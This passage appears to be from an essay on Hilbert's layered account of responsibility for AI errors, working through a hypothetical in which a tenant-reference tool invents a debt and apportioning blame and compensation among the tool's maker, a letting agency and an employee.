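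Hilbert compares a language model to a die. The manufacturer of a fair die chooses to give it six equal sides, but doesn't choose the result of any particular roll. If rolling the same number five times in a row caused damage, the manufacturer could foresee this, and a clear warning might shift responsibility to the player. The probability of such a run is (1/6)⁴, or about 0.08%. (Hilbert gives 0.01%, which is roughly the probability for one particular number.) Similarly, the maker of the reference tool never chose to accuse this tenant, but its decisions affected how often the tool invents debts.

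The layers help in deciding whom to question, and they rule out blaming the software alone. But an intentional contribution isn't necessarily a culpable one. The landlord intentionally asked for a reference, and without his request the false one would not have reached him, yet he did nothing wrong. Hilbert allows for this by grading responsibility according to what each party knew or should have known, so responsibility in his account depends largely on knowledge and foreseeability, although his title credits intention. Intention alone would not be enough, because carelessness often involves no relevant intention. The employee, for example, never formed any intention about the tenant's supposed debt.

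Dividing responsibility into shares also suits compensation better than blame, because only payments have to add up to a fixed total. Hilbert claims that American courts are converging on company responsibility, and illustrates this with four cases. He discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI. His argument doesn't depend on that work, but it is a reason to seek a second opinion on his claim about the courts.

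### Who answers for the false debt

Suppose an investigation into the tenant's reference makes the following findings, one for each of Hilbert's layers:

- The maker trained the tool to produce references that landlords rated as complete, so it rarely leaves the rent history blank.
- In the maker's own tests, the tool turned a deposit into a debt in one reference out of 200. The maker told customers only that it was "99.5% accurate".
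- The agency allowed three minutes per reference and turned off the display of the tenant's account.
- The employee asked for "a standard reference", read the draft once and sent it.
- A week later the tenant obtained a copy and complained. The employee told his manager that day, but the agency took two weeks to correct it, and a second landlord turned her down in the meantime.

The maker, the agency and the employee then have different things to explain, and their blame doesn't match what they should pay:

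| | Must explain | Blame | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | What its tests showed and why it did not warn customers | Serious, because it knew about this particular error | €350, to the agency |
| Agency | The time limit, the missing account display and the two-week delay | Serious, because it made checking difficult and ignored a complaint | €2,100 to the tenant, of which it recovers €350 |
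| Employee | What he checked before sending the reference | Slight, because he could have opened her account in another program but had little time | Nothing |

Each company's share depends on when the tenant incurred her costs, which were €700 a week for three weeks. The maker and the agency both contributed to the original error, which caused the first week's costs, so they could reasonably pay €350 each. The agency's delay caused the remaining €1,400. The agency should pay the tenant the full €2,100 at once, so that she does not have to wait while the two companies argue about their shares. It should then recover €350 from the maker, if their contract or national law allows it.

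"The agency" here means particular managers as well as the company. Whoever turned off the account display should explain that decision, and whoever received the complaint should explain the delay. Both remain responsible even after the company pays.

If the maker had warned about confused deposits and displayed the tenant's account beside every claim about money, an employee who had enough time to check the display but ignored it would bear much more of the blame, and the maker perhaps none. The agency would still have to pay, because the employee made the mistake while doing his job.

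The employee might instead have quarrelled with the tenant and told the tool to say she owed rent, knowing that she didn't. He would be fully to blame for the lie, and losing his job would be a fair sanction. The maker would not be at fault, since no reasonable safeguard could tell that the debt he typed in was false. Even if its managers had done everything they should, the agency might still have to compensate the tenant if a court found the lie closely enough connected with his work. It could then try to recover the money from him.
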